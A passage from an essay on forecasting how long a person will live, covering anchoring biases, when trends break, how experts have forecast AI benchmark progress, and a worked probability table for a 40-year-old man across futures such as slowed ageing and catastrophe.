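One reason to expect slow change is that people's predictions often stray too far from the typical outcome after they hear a vivid story. In a study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, people read several paragraphs, each about a student teacher's practice lesson. Some rated the lessons, and others predicted how good the teachers would be five years later. The predictions were as extreme as the ratings, although a single lesson is very weak evidence about someone's career. A good forecaster would have predicted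 that every teacher would be much closer to average. An exciting result in mice may mislead people about human lifespans in the same way.

Life extension has its own record of failed promises, including de Grey's two missed dates for rejuvenating mice. Earlier technological revolutions are stronger evidence for slow change. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 twenty years later, while computers became vastly more powerful. Yet life expectancy in rich countries did not visibly start rising faster, and in many of them it has risen more slowly since about 2012. If making one of biology's main tools 100,000 times cheaper did not speed up the rise in life expectancy, there is good reason to doubt that the next tool will.

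Death rates might have fallen even more slowly without genomics, so the technology may have helped even though the curve stayed smooth. But a forecaster only needs to know how fast death rates will fall, and extending the old trend gave a more accurate forecast than relying on the hopes for genomics.

### When a trend stops being a guide

A trend is informative only while its causes persist. American death rates from HIV rose for more than a decade, then fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997, after doctors began to combine several drugs. A forecast for 1997 based on the earlier trend would have been badly wrong, while someone who knew about the drug trials could have done much better. The fall barely affected overall life expectancy, because HIV caused only a small share of deaths. A drug that slowed ageing could have a much larger effect, because it would act on most causes of death.

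Very few past technologies are also comparable to an AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work. The industrial revolution may be the closest, and the long rise in life expectancy followed it. A forecaster in 1800 who extended the trend of the previous few centuries would have expected almost no rise.

Even a forecaster who knows nothing about technology should not treat a break as impossible. If an event has not happened in n years, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it will happen in the next m years at

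m / (n + m + 1)

Oeppen and Vaupel's line begins in 1840. In the 186 years since, life expectancy has never risen by a year per year for long, and no catastrophe has killed most people. The formula gives an 18% chance of a break of either kind in the next 40 years. Starting the count 10,000 years ago, around the beginning of farming, gives 0.4%. The formula provides no way to choose the starting date, so the past record alone supports anything from a negligible chance to a substantial one.

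Slow change is the right expectation for someone with few years left to live. An 80-year-old American man has 8.5 years left on average, so a treatment now in early trials will probably come too late for him. Slow change is also a reasonable central forecast for a younger person who thinks a break from the trend is less likely than not. But extending the trend is a poor way to estimate how likely a break is, because it assumes there won't be one.

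### Experts and AI benchmarks

We can test whether experts adjust too little by comparing their forecasts of AI progress with what happened. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

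The experts seem to have anchored on existing scores. According to a comment below the article, the four leading models at the time had each solved one problem out of 15, or about 7%, so the median expert expected the score only to double, to about 14%, in 2026. But GPT-5.2 solved just five of the 15, according to the same comment, and the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so the advance was smaller than it looks from the best score alone. Luck also matters with so few problems. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about one time in twenty.

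Experts may underestimate exponential growth, judging by forecasts that a Forecasting Research Institute panel made in spring 2026. The panel predicted the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would complete 80% of the time. The median expert expected this to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would pass eight hours in 2027, but the median expert said 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the public 2037. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but for both of their forecasts to be right, it would have to begin almost immediately. An earlier study by the institute found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

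Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, a test of computer security skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. One likely reason is that some forecasters argued that the benchmark was hard instead of extending the existing trend. This is evidence for extending trends, but the recent trend in AI is fast, so people who expect slow change have to explain why it will stop.

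The evidence that experts underestimate AI is therefore fairly good but uneven, and anchoring is only one possible cause. Even if they do underestimate AI, they may not underestimate how fast death rates will fall. A benchmark measures whether a system can solve a set problem with a known answer. To lower death rates, someone must find a treatment, test it on people, win approval and get it to patients.

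Suppose a new medicine takes 12 years to develop, with four years for discovery and eight for trials and approval. If AI made discovery ten times faster, development would still take 8.4 years. Even if death rates then fell proportionally faster, by 1.43% a year instead of 1%, the eight-year doubling rule implies that life expectancy after 40 years would be only about two years higher. AI would matter far more if it led to a treatment for ageing itself, but benchmark scores provide little evidence about whether such a treatment is possible.

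### A procedure for one person

A forecaster can use the past trend without assuming that it will continue:

1. Start with the cohort life expectancy for the person's age and sex.
2. List the events that could break the trend, in both directions.
3. Give each event a probability and a date.
4. Work out the chance of living to various ages in each future, and average the results using the probabilities.

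People tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a chain succeeds, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things happens. Listing the events separately corrects this error. In a study by Maya Bar-Hillel that Tversky and Kahneman describe, most people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red to a bet with even odds, although the chance of drawing seven reds is only 48%. They also preferred the even bet to betting on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, although the chance of that is 52%.

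People may be too hopeful about a cure for ageing if they think of it as a single event, because several steps must all succeed before it reaches a particular person. But any one of several events could break the trend, so people who dismiss each one individually may be too confident that life will go on as usual.

Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, suggests weakening an anchor by briefly considering a number that is clearly wrong in the opposite direction. Someone who starts from 85 might consider both dying at 50 and living to 1,000. However, according to the same essay, attempts to correct anchoring have generally not worked very well.

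The table applies the procedure to a man who is 40 in 2026. All probabilities and dates are illustrative. The starting figure is 45 more years, which would take him to 85, about the age that the ONS cohort figure gives for a man of 26. The 10% chance of an end to ageing is a 20% chance that a cure arrives by 2051 multiplied by a 50% chance that he can get it and wants it.

| Future | Probability | What happens | Average years left |
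|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 52% | Death rates follow the official projection | 45 |
| Progress stops | 10% | Death rates stay at today's level | 42 |
| Ageing slows | 20% | From 65, his risk of death rises half as fast | 55 |
| Ageing ends | 10% | From 65, his risk of death stays at 0.1% a year | 935 |
| Catastrophe | 8% | Everyone dies when he is 60 | 20 |

No single break has more than a 20% chance, but together they have a 48% chance. The years left in each row account for the chance that he dies before the event, such as the roughly 9% chance that he dies of ordinary causes before a cure could reach him at 65.

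His average remaining life is 134 years, and 94 of those come from the 10% chance that ageing ends. The other four futures together average just under 45 years, almost exactly the starting figure, because the losses from catastrophe and stagnation roughly cancel the gain from slower ageing. The median age at death rises only from 87 to 88.

The chances of reaching particular ages are more useful. These estimates use the eight-year doubling rule, scaled to fit the starting figure.

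| Age | Chance with no break | Chance with all five futures |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 91% | 84% |
| 85 | 56% | 56% |
| 95 | 25% | 34% |
| 120 | almost 0% | 11% |

His chance of reaching 85 is the same in both columns. But he is almost twice as likely to die before 65 as the official projection implies, and he needs to plan for a one-in-three chance of reaching 95.

If we lower the chance that ageing ends from 10% to 1% and add those nine percentage points to the future with no break, the average falls from 134 years to about 54, while the median falls by only a year and a half.

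At his age, the date of the cure matters less than the probabilities. If faster AI progress brought the cure forward by five years, his chance of living to receive it would rise only from 9.1% to 9.5%.
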